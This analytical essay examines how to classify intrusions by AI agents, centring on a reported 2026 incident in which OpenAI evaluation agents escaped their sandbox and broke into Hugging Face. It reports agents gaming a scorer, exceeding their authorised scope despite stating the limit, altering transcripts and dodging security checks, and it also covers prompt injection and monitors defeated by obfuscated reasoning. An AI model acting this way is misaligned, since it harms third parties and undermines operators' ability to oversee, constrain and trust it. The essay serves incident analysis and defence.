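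Now suppose an employee of the testing company had typed the payment company's address into the list of targets by mistake. The agent would have done what its operator told it to, so this would be a directed intrusion caused by human error, although the payment company's logs might look the same. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that attackers use agentic frameworks made for penetration testing, so the payment company also cannot infer from the tools it finds that the intrusion came from an honest test.

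#### An agent reads planted text

An outsider plants text on a web page that tells a data company's agent to send Harrow's customer list to a certain address. The agent doesn't have the list, so it breaks into Harrow's database to get it. The outsider asked only for the list, but "hijacked" is still the best description because the agent broke in to carry out that request.

The harder case has no adversary. The agent might find an old set-up guide that gives an administrator's password for failed logins, and use it when its own login fails. The guide's author intended no attack, and the operator never mentioned the password. The agent's use of the password is uninstructed because neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to use it.

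The same reasoning applies to the notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another. An agent that followed a note was in a sense following instructions, but those instructions came from another of the operator's agents. If such notes counted as instructions from an adversarial source, a laboratory could reclassify almost any incident involving several agents as a hijacking.

If the data company is one of Harrow's suppliers, Harrow's analyst also has to decide whether to record it as the actor. Under Verizon's rule, a business partner is the actor only if it initiated the incident, not merely because an attacker used it as a route. The data company is therefore not the actor if an outsider hijacked its agent. It is unclear how the rule applies if the agent was uninstructed, because the company started the agent but did not tell it to break in.

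#### A criminal's agent exceeds its orders

An extortionist tells an agent to copy a hospital's files without damaging anything, but the agent also deletes the backups. Under a literal reading of the agencies' definition, the extortionist has had an SI control incident, because the agent broke a limit its operator had set. Although nobody expects criminals to report such incidents, knowing that the agent disobeyed could matter to the hospital's negotiators, who might otherwise take the deletion as a deliberate threat and misjudge what the extortionist will do next.

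The agencies' definition classifies actions, and one intrusion can contain several kinds. Here, a person directed the break-in and the copying, but nobody directed the deletion. An investigator who must choose one label for the whole intrusion should choose "directed" and note the deletion as an exception.

#### An evaluation asks for exploitation

The break-in at Hugging Face is better described as uninstructed than directed. OpenAI gave the agents the task of attacking the test's own targets, and the sandbox was meant to keep them away from everyone else's systems. One could still argue that OpenAI directed this kind of attack, even though it did not name Hugging Face as a target, because the test asked for exploitation and ran without the usual filters.

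The argument does show how much an operator's own choices affect the risk. An operator that asks for break-ins and turns off refusals relies heavily on its sandbox and written limits. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents instructions that clearly state the task's scope and any rules of engagement. An operator that wrote no such limits can still say afterwards that they were implicit, and has an incentive to, because "the agent acted without instructions" sounds better than "we gave it poor instructions". A fair test is to show an outsider the instructions from before the run and ask whether those instructions told the agent to leave other companies alone.

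### The argument that it was an accident

Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said on the day OpenAI disclosed its role that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It is tempting to conclude that the intrusion was an accident. The argument runs as follows:

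1. An attack requires somebody who means harm.
2. No person meant to harm Hugging Face.
3. An AI agent cannot mean harm in the relevant sense.
4. A harmful event that is not an attack is an accident.
5. Therefore the intrusion was an accident and not an attack.

An attack requires, at most, somebody who means to get in without permission. Some official sources support a stricter requirement, that somebody means harm. NIST's glossary defines an attack as a kind of "malicious activity", and STIX defines threat actors by malicious intent. But security teams also count intruders who wish the victim no harm. VERIS lists curiosity as a motive, and OASIS Open lists thrill-seeking. A teenager who reads a company's private files for fun has attacked the company in the ordinary sense of the word. In the July case, nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant to get in without permission, so the word "attack"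 doesn't fit even under the looser requirement.

There is good evidence that no person meant harm. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet and had no obvious reason to want Hugging Face's data. Delangue's statement adds a little support, since victims don't usually make excuses for intruders. But it came only a day after the two companies had connected their investigations, so it was more an expression of trust than a finding.

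Whether an AI agent can mean harm is much more contentious. An agent's records may show what it was trying to do, but people disagree about whether that amounts to intent. The argument fails even if an agent cannot mean harm, because some harmful events are neither attacks nor accidents.

#### Carelessness

Most people would distinguish a driver who ignores a brake warning for a week and then hits a cyclist from one whose brakes fail because of a sudden, undetectable fault, even though neither intended to hit anyone. *Rogue AI Agent Allegedly Hack Hugging Face*, a sceptical assessment by the security company Truesec, makes a similar point about the July incident. It argues that OpenAI appeared to have let an agent work on a hacking problem for days without human supervision, which suggested inadequate controls whether or not OpenAI believed its sandbox was secure. It also warns that OpenAI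 had an incentive to emphasise its model's capabilities and steer attention away from its own security practices.

Truesec was working from early reports and recommended caution. Its case became stronger when OpenAI later reported that responders had traced suspicious activity to the same hacking test in June and let the run continue. This makes "accident" an incomplete description, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI was legally negligent.

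Existing schemes classify carelessness differently. STIX classifies an employee who causes harm through distraction or poor training as "accidental". VERIS makes a finer distinction, counting an employee whose policy violation helped an intruder as an actor in the breach, but not one who let the intruder in through a mistaken setting.

#### Adaptation

The other objection concerns how the intruder behaves when defenders try to stop it. NIST uses the term "threat shifting" for the ways adversaries respond to defences, such as delaying an attack, choosing a less protected target, committing more resources or changing their method. NIST does not describe accidents, equipment failures or storms in this way, and these do not adapt to defences.

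The July agents changed their method. They regained access after Hugging Face closed one path, and when OpenAI rebuilt its package store, agents found a different weakness within two days. They may not have known that anyone was trying to stop them. With many agents trying many routes, some would have found another opening anyway. Whether they knew makes little difference to the defender. Either way, closing one route removes less of the danger than it would with an ordinary fault, so an estimate based on how often that route had failed in the past would be too optimistic.

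Adaptation doesn't prove intent, as someone who prefers the word "accident" could point out. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without malice, and doctors still plan for that resistance. Likewise, a security team can accept that nobody meant harm and still defend itself as it would against an adversary.

#### The case against "attack"

There is also a good argument against the word "attack", which suggests an enemy with a reason to choose this victim. A company that believes it has such an enemy may make bad decisions, such as looking for a rival who wanted its data or expecting arrests to prevent the next intrusion. If analysts recorded the July case as espionage because the agents took private datasets, the breach statistics would wrongly attribute it to a spy.

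Deterrence is the clearest problem. The title of Richard Werner's August 2026 TechRadar opinion piece, *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, expresses the worry. The threat of prison gives a human thief a reason to stop, but no such person was behind the July intrusion. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it learned who was responsible, and The Record noted that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint.

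The title goes a little too far, though, because the agents had an operator, and legal or public pressure can still influence an operator.

The objection to "attack" is therefore right about motive and partly right about deterrence, but it gives defenders no reason to respond more slowly or search less thoroughly. Once the evidence supports it, "uninstructed intrusion" is a better term than "attack" or "accident", because it means that someone's system was broken into and nobody ordered it, without implying that the operator was blameless.

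### Whether the source adapts, and whether anyone directed it

The dispute over "attack" and "accident" conflates two independent questions: whether the source of the harm adapts when defenders get in its way, and whether anyone directed it to cause the harm.

| | Somebody directed it | Nobody directed it |
|---|---|---|
| **It adapts** | A human thief; a directed agent; a hijacked agent | The agents that broke into Hugging Face |
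| **It doesn't adapt** | A criminal's script that tries a fixed list of passwords | A power failure; a misaddressed email |

Older schemes could usually treat whether an intruder adapts to defences and whether it means to break in as one question, because most intruders that adapted were people, and people who broke in generally meant to. AI agents that adapt without an adversary's motive are difficult to classify because defenders still need the defences they would use against an adversary.

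Both answers can be matters of degree. An agent may try two alternatives and then give up. The extortionist directed some of their agent's actions but not others.

A victim can often judge adaptation within hours from its own logs, by looking at what the intruder did after something blocked it. To judge direction, the victim usually needs the operator's instructions and whatever text the agent read, which it doesn't have. Hugging Face had seen its intruder regain access by 13 July, but it didn't learn until the following week that a laboratory's test was responsible.

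Harrow should therefore base containment on the intruder's adaptation and leave the question of direction open in its incident record. VERIS has separate motive values for "unknown" and "not applicable". Harrow should enter "unknown" until it has evidence from the operator, because "not applicable" would mean it had already established that the action was unintentional.

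## What an agent's records show about its purpose

Investigators of a break-in by a person can rarely read what the intruder was thinking. The operator of an AI agent may have a close equivalent in the reasoning the model wrote before each action. OpenAI had such records for the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Three outside researchers studied the records and concluded that the agents' main goal was different from the one OpenAI first announced. How much weight that conclusion deserves depends partly on what it means for an agent to have a goal.

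### Three views of intention in machines

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) described three ways to predict a thing's behaviour. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, we assume that a thing will work as its makers intended, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in great detail from the intentional stance really does have beliefs and desires.

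Dennett's intentional strategy was useful in July, though it can look too generous because he is willing to apply it to thermostats. The design stance failed then, since the agents were designed to stay in their sandbox and did not. An agent that wanted to pass its test, and believed that Hugging Face held something helpful, should have looked for files about the test, ignored most others and tried a new route when one closed. The agents largely did this. Hugging Face's summary, which Schneier on Security reproduces, lists only five customer datasets whose content the intruder accessed, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or the related CyberGym.

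Several combinations of beliefs and desires can fit the same behaviour. An agent looking for the test's answers and an agent trying to learn how the test was scored might both open those five datasets.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more exact test. An agent intended an outcome if a different action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to bring the outcome about. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would no longer want the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He would still want the fire if something else were going to destroy the car, so he did not intend to destroy it.

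Steps towards a goal count as intended too. A robot fetching coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there. By this test, the July agents intended to break in, because they would have had no reason to if they could have got the same files without doing so. They did not intend the harm to Hugging Face, which was a side effect, as in the example of Alice's car. Ward and colleagues define what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent is broader and also covers side effects that were almost certain to follow.

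An agent may also break in for several reasons, none of which explains the break-in alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent values the scoring code at 5, other agents' solutions at 3 and some spare login keys at 1, and that the effort of breaking in subtracts 1. Breaking in is worth 5 + 3 + 1 − 1 = 8, and not breaking in is worth 0. If the agent would get the scoring code either way, not breaking in would be worth 5, still less than 8. If it would get both the code and the solutions either way, not breaking in would be worth 8, the same as breaking in. No smaller set of outcomes makes the two choices equal, so the agent intended to get the code and the solutions, and the keys were a side benefit.

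To apply the test properly, someone has to rerun the agent with the outcome guaranteed and see what it does. Nobody outside OpenAI could do this for the July agents, because the company had locked away the main model. Sometimes, though, events approximate the test. Ward and colleagues show that behaviour reveals an agent's own reasons only if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning roughly that it would choose well however its circumstances changed. The July agents were far from robustly optimal.

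In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) assume that present AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. Because much of the law makes liability depend on intention, a person who acted through a machine might escape liability. They propose objective standards, which measure conduct regardless of the machine's state of mind. They call the people who design, deploy and use AI "the real parties in interest".

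Under this approach, the question about July is whether OpenAI was careful enough with its sandbox, its test and its alerts. The answer doesn't depend on what the agents wanted, which is an advantage when judging OpenAI but doesn't help a defender predict what the agent will try next. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) take a middle position. They use a set of factors to decide when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without granting the system legal personhood.

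Investigators can describe an agent's purpose in an incident report without choosing between these views. They can use "purpose" for a claim about what the agent would have done if things had been different, and evidence can support or undermine that claim. In that sense, they can fairly say that the July agents wanted or believed something, whether or not those wants and beliefs are like a person's.

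### The METR and Redwood Research inquiry

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the outside account of the agents' purpose. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. METR had earlier described what such an inquiry could look like. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned for two days and invited them back when they pointed out gaps in the data. It did not pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

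The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident were out of scope. The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of the agents' main message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

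They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Much of the trouble began with tasks that nobody could solve. ExploitGym tells an agent to attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

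Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read in the ExploitGym paper that a flag counted only if the agent obtained it through the specified weakness. They inferred that a scorer would read their transcripts to check. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped to learn how it worked from records of earlier test runs on Hugging Face.

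The agents wrongly believed that the scorer made this check. OpenAI's version did not, so the flags the agents already had would have earned full marks. Dennett observes that a false belief usually arises from true ones. In this case, the agents had read the paper correctly but assumed that OpenAI had followed it.

### Answers or scoring rules

On 21 July, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said they had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face's summary of 27 July also described an attempt to steal the solutions, and HiddenLayer drew a similar conclusion from the agents' stored files. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that learning about the scorer seemed to have mattered more than obtaining the solutions.

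The figures come from 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when the most new agents joined. An AI model read the transcripts and marked every reason each agent appeared to have.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
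| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The table alone only weakly supports the new account, since 97 and 89 are close and most agents evidently had both reasons. When the model had to assign each agent one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30 percent. Wijk and colleagues say that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

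The agents' actions are better evidence of their purpose. According to OpenAI's August account, most of them already had the correct flag, and many kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding it. This is close to the test that Ward and colleagues propose. These agents preferred to continue even though they had the flag, so a desire for the flag cannot by itself explain the attack.

Some agents probably used "solution" to mean a full working attack, not just the flag, and wanted one to satisfy the check they imagined. But many were already confident that their task was impossible, and if it was, there was no working attack to steal.

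One of the main coordinating agents had a more ambitious aim. It sent other agents to check whether Hugging Face's machines were connected to the programs under attack in the test. They found no connection, and the coordinating agent then seems to have stopped pursuing the intrusion, as one would expect if it was looking for that connection.

OpenAI has moved only part of the way towards the inquiry's view. In August it still called looking up solutions "a primary driver" of the incident, but added that reasoning about the scorer led many agents to continue. The difference from July is understandable, because OpenAI published its July findings, which it called preliminary, one day after connecting its agents with the intrusion. Files taken from Hugging Face would have looked much the same under either motive, so telling the motives apart required the transcripts.

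The agents' motive affects what others should do. If the agents had wanted only answers, companies could protect themselves by keeping answer files off the internet, but if they wanted to understand the scoring, anyone who stores records of test runs is a possible target. A laboratory could also reduce the temptation by telling agents accurately how it will score them and giving them a way to report that a task is impossible. OpenAI lists the lack of a "safe exit" from difficult tasks among the causes.

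### What the agents wrote about their limits

The transcripts are much clearer on whether the agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues ran automated searches over 10 to 30 transcripts and often found such statements. They found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. OpenAI published a similar passage, in which an agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and added, "Yet goal solution."

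Recognising the limit seldom changed what an agent did. Of 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90 percent took part. One refused because it judged the activity malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person), and the email was never sent. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to what other agents were doing, but none that did.

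In Ward and colleagues' terms, the agents foresaw that they would exceed their limits but did not do so for its own sake. That fits with the agent that gave up the email, since it lost little by doing so. Not exceeding the limits for its own sake is a weak excuse, as it would be for Bob. For an operator, an agent's ability to state a rule correctly is poor evidence that it will follow the rule when doing so would get in the way of its goal.

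These passages are also some of the best evidence that the agents were not instructed to intrude, because the agents read their instructions as excluding it. The evidence is a little weaker for agents that joined later, because they found requests and assignments from other agents on the board and may have taken these as instructions. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings.

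### How far to trust the inquiry

OpenAI chose the material, selecting most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the main message board. To check for gaps, Wijk and colleagues took 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity. But the collection leaves out most of the tens of thousands of agents in the same tests, so the findings cannot show how a typical agent behaved when it did not meet the others.

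OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, and the researchers had to paraphrase the rest. They say that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. In Wijk and colleagues' own PDF of the report, they also say they were concerned that their work might discourage laboratories from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some judgement calls in drafting and editing.

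The volume of text was a bigger problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, and three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days. The researchers delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had. A model from another company would have been better for at least some of the checking, although it would have had to read OpenAI's confidential records.

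The agents had also altered parts of about 7 percent of the examined transcripts, apparently as small, obvious experiments. OpenAI's technical report says that no such attempt the company observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the researchers received a different version of the records than OpenAI's monitors use.

These limits matter most for the 60 and 30 percent figures, which deserve much less confidence because they depend heavily on the model's judgement. People can read the quoted passages about scope for themselves, and no one has to classify motives to see that agents carried on after obtaining the flag.

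### Whether written reasoning shows what drives a model

Even a complete and unaltered transcript might not show why an agent acted, because a model's chain of thought can leave out things that influenced what it did. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent.

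Both models are now old, and the questions were short. In an attack that takes days, an agent has to keep track of a long plan, and writing it down helps, so its reasoning is more likely to contain the steps that matter. The July agents' reasoning was often strikingly frank, and the researchers noticed no agent interested in falsifying it, even among those that wanted to falsify the record of their actions.

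That frankness depends on training. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat. The model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning but still cheated often. An investigator should therefore ask how a model was trained before relying on its reasoning. OpenAI removed some details about the internal research model's training from the published inquiry, so outside readers cannot fully judge how reliable the July agents' reasoning is.

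What an agent writes is generally better evidence than what it leaves out. If an agent writes that it is exceeding its task and then does so, that is strong evidence that it had recognised the limit. If it never mentions hiding from people, that is only weak evidence that it was not trying to hide. The inquiry found frequent reasoning about getting past automated security checks and very little about evading humans. Wijk and colleagues accept that the second finding needs more caution.

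A different problem, which Dennett identified long before language models existed, is that putting a desire into words can make it look more exact than it is. In his example, a customer asks for some baked beans and the waiter asks how many. Asking for an agent's single main motive may likewise assume more precision than the agent's desires have. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined in the hope of finding something interesting. For such an agent, "the scorer" and "the solutions" may both be too precise as answers.

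### What a victim can infer from its own logs

A victim has none of this reasoning when it begins investigating. Hugging Face gave no purpose for the intrusion in its notice of 16 July. It gave one in its summary eleven days later, but by then OpenAI had identified the agents and the test, and Hugging Face had matched its own logs with records from the agents' outside base, which included their submissions to the evaluation.

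The victim's logs show what the intruder searched for, what it copied and what it passed over. It chose five datasets about hacking tests from everything on Hugging Face, which suggests that it was interested in those tests. The logs cannot show whether it wanted the answers or the scoring rules, whether it had misunderstood how it would be scored, or whether it knew it was acting outside its allowed limits.

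Logs can also make an intruder look more calculating than it was. Hugging Face's first notice mentioned separating real damage from "decoy activity", which implies an attempt to mislead. The agents may have made such attempts; for example, they gave several malicious uploads and changes harmless-sounding descriptions. But hundreds of agents were also trying different things at once and getting in each other's way, so some of the apparent decoys could have been failed attempts by other agents.

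If an agent broke into Harrow, the dental software firm, Harrow's analyst could safely write that the intruder looked for the customer database, copied it and ignored the payroll files. Writing that the intruder wanted to sell patient data would be a guess. A list of two or three possible purposes, with what the intruder would probably do next under each, would be more useful. When the operator is found, Harrow can ask what task the agent had, what it believed would count as success, and whether it kept going after it had what it needed.

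## Worms that went further than their authors meant

Security teams have faced intruders of unknown purpose before. In November 1988 a program broke into computers across the United States overnight, and the people who stopped it did not know who had written it or why. It was a worm, which *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines as a program that can run on its own and copy a working version of itself to other machines. That worm and two later ones, Welchia and NotPetya, show which response practices still work against AI agents.

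### The Morris worm, 1988

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm on 2 November 1988. According to the Second Circuit's ruling in his criminal appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how weak security was on computer networks. He released the worm from a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide his connection to it. It got into computers by exploiting flaws in two common programs, guessing passwords, and using links between machines that let each other's users log in without a password.

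Morris wanted the worm to go unnoticed, so he had it check whether a machine already had a copy, to keep copies from piling up. A defender could have exploited this check by making a clean machine answer "yes", so Morris had the worm ignore the answer one time in seven. The court said the worm copied itself on every seventh "yes". Spafford, who worked from reconstructed code, found that about one copy in seven skipped the check and never shut down.

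Even at a rate of one in seven, permanent copies would build up on a machine that the worm entered often. On average, seventy entries would leave ten. A physics department machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts to enter it in seven and a half hours. If all of them had succeeded, about 32 permanent copies would have remained.

The check also failed in ways Morris had not planned. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) explains that copies arriving within seconds of each other could fail to detect one another, and that the check could time out on a slow machine. Overloaded machines therefore accumulated still more copies. At the University of Utah, the number of processes waiting to run on one machine reached about 100, compared with fewer than ten on a normal night. People noticed the worm because of this overload.

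Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected. The usual figure is 6,000. According to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, it came from taking an estimate that a tenth of MIT's machines were infected and applying that share to the whole Internet, which had about 60,000 computers. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate.

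#### Analysis without an author

By early the next morning, programmers at Berkeley and MIT had captured copies of the worm. They wanted to know how to stop it, whether it had damaged any data, and whether it had left anything behind that would go off later. They could answer all three questions from the code without knowing who wrote it.

The technical response was largely complete before the responders knew who had written the worm. Berkeley had interim measures ready by 5 a.m. That evening, a group at Purdue University confirmed that creating a folder with one particular name kept the worm from installing itself. Berkeley posted its final set of repairs for the mail program at 5:20 p.m. on 4 November. About four hours later, a *New York Times* reporter told Spafford that he had identified the author.

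Many sites shut down their mail because the Morris worm spread through a mail program. Eichin and Rochlis call this a serious mistake, because it delayed some critical messages by up to twenty hours while the worm could still get in by other routes. One delayed message came indirectly from Morris. When he saw how fast the worm was spreading, he contacted a friend at Harvard, who at 3:34 a.m. anonymously posted instructions for stopping it, but they took more than a day to get through.

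Partial repairs caused trouble too. Purdue found that the worm had reinfected machines whose mail program had already been repaired. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for more than twelve hours that this repair was not enough, but had not made this public.

#### What the code showed about purpose

Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, compared three reconstructions of the worm's code. The worm had no instructions to destroy data and sent no stolen information anywhere, so Spafford judged it "benign in intent", provided that only one version existed. But it hid itself carefully and had no mechanism to halt its spread, so he concluded that someone had meant it to spread widely.

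The code could not show why the worm was written. People suggested revenge, curiosity and a wish to impress someone, but Spafford treated all of these as speculation. He thought one part of the code might have been an attempt to cast suspicion on Berkeley. It was supposed to contact a machine there after roughly one infection in fifteen, but a programming error prevented it from sending anything.

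Investigators identified Morris through people and records. The FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018) says that another friend anonymously called *The New York Times* to say the worm was a harmless experiment gone wrong, and accidentally referred to its author by his initials. The FBI then confirmed it was Morris through interviews and his decrypted files. Eichin and Rochlis report that Cornell's mail logs showed tests of one of the attacks from 19 October.

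Cornell's own inquiry found no evidence that Morris had wanted the worm to copy itself uncontrollably, but concluded that he had shown "reckless disregard" for the probable consequences. Comer (1989) circulated the university newspaper's account of the findings in *a nice summary of the Cornell report*.

#### The first CERT

GAO found that many users did not know whom to tell about the worm, and that nobody was clearly responsible for protecting the network. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, responded by setting up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University.

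Accounts differ on what prompted the decision to create the team. Spafford credits a separate break-in on 29 November, which led officials to disconnect two major networks from each other. But Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) dates the agreement to 14 November and the announcement to 6 December. If those dates are right, the break-in could at most have added urgency to the plan.

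When it announced CERT, DARPA (1988) argued that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house to deal with such threats. CERT would put experts in touch with affected users and the authorities, and coordinate repairs. It began with a limited remit, and Spafford worried that other networks would need their own teams and that these might become rivals.

#### *United States v. Morris*

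A jury convicted Morris under a provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The provision applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby damages information or prevents its authorised use, causing a loss of at least $1,000. Morris appealed, arguing that the government had to prove he intended both to access the machines and to prevent people from using them.

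In 1991 the Second Circuit held that the government had to prove intent to gain unauthorised access, but not intent to cause damage. The judges relied mainly on a change in the law's wording. The 1984 version had put "knowingly" before both the access and the harm, but in 1986 Congress put "intentionally" before the access alone. The court acknowledged that some passages in the congressional record supported the opposite reading.

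Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his access, because he had legitimate accounts at several universities on the network. The court replied that he had used flaws in the two programs to get into other computers, which was unrelated to the programs' purpose. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Kerr (2003) notes that another appeals court reached the same conclusion about intent in 1996, under a later version of the law.

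The ruling covers someone who means to break in but not to cause damage. It does not settle the legal position of an operator such as OpenAI, which meant to keep its agents out of other people's systems.

### Welchia, 2003

Welchia, also called Nachi, appeared in August 2003, about a week after the Blaster worm began spreading through a flaw in Windows. Bekker (2003) reported in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* that Welchia got in through the same flaw, removed any copy of Blaster it found, and tried to download Microsoft's patch. A hidden message in its code, which F-Secure reproduces, included the word "sorry" and a notice that the worm would remove itself in 2004. It was set to stop working when the computer's clock reached that year.

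Whatever its author's purpose, the Welchia worm created so much traffic searching for new machines that it slowed or blocked whole networks, and Air Canada had problems with passenger check-in. Symantec, a security company, rated Welchia four out of five for severity and warned that it made computers unstable. In InternetNews' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, Symantec's Vincent Weafer called it "even more problematic" because of the way it spread. It could also enter through a second flaw, so a company that had installed the patch against Blaster was still at risk.

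Welchia probably made the machines it patched safer from Blaster. Microsoft had published the patch a month earlier, and owners who had not installed it were helping Blaster spread to everyone else. But those owners had not agreed to Welchia's update, could not test it first, and had no say over when their machines restarted. A hospital, for example, may have a good reason to delay an update on a computer that runs medical equipment.

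A network administrator who found the hidden message on the first morning would still have had to disconnect infected machines, remove the worm and install the patches, because the traffic was harmful whatever the author wanted. The message might also have been false, or somebody might have altered the rest of the program. According to The Register, a later version, Nachi-B, removed a different worm and could display a text referring to the atomic bombs of the Second World War.

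A good purpose affects what defenders should expect next. An administrator who had analysed the worm's code could worry less about theft and more about the network traffic it generated. The same applies to an agent that breaks into Harrow, the dental software firm, and repairs a flaw there. Even if the agent left a polite note, Harrow should still respond as it would to any intruder and check the repair.

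### NotPetya, 2017

NotPetya spread on 27 June 2017 through a tampered update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used for their taxes. Inside a company's network, it moved between machines using stolen credentials and Windows flaws that Microsoft had already patched. It made machines unusable and displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not recover the data, so its effect was sabotage.

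Most of the evidence points to Ukraine as the target, but the worm also reached the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and the Russian oil company Rosneft. Maersk estimated its losses at $200 million to $300 million, and a former White House official put the worldwide total at more than $10 billion.

NotPetya spread mainly within the networks it had already entered, rather than searching the whole Internet for victims. This did not confine it to Ukraine, because international companies' networks cross borders, and one office with the accounting program could expose a company's offices everywhere. Outsiders cannot tell whether the worm's authors overlooked this or did not care.

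Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya within days. Britain and the United States publicly attributed the worm to the Russian military on 15 February 2018, more than seven months after the attack, and other governments followed. In October 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks.

NotPetya's victims had to act quickly. Maersk had to reinstall thousands of servers and tens of thousands of computers within about ten days. The ransom demand was also a poor guide to the attackers' motive, and a company that believed it might have lost time and money trying to pay.

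### Worms and agents compared

| | Worm | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Steps** | The author writes them in advance | The model chooses each one after reading the result of the last |
| **What a victim can capture** | Usually the whole program | Scripts, notes and commands, but rarely the model |
| **Where it runs** | On the victims' machines | Often on the operator's or model provider's machines |
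| **Evidence of purpose** | Little in the code | Possibly a lot in the operator's records |
| **The human decision** | The author chose to release it | The operator of an uninstructed agent may have meant to confine it |

The same defence can work against every copy of a worm if the worm's code doesn't change. Purdue's specially named folder worked on one machine after another because every copy of the Morris worm made the same check. NotPetya had a similar weakness, and researchers found within a day that creating a certain file would protect a machine. An agent that met such an obstacle might find another route, as OpenAI's agents did after the company rebuilt its package store.

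The lack of a complete sample matters just as much. Once the 1988 teams had reconstructed the code, they could tell everyone what the worm did and, more reassuringly, what it did not do. A script that an agent leaves at Harrow shows only what that script does. Another victim of the same agent may find different scripts, and even someone with a copy of the model could not be sure what the agent would do next. Victims should still share addresses, stolen credentials and methods, but each has to search its own systems.

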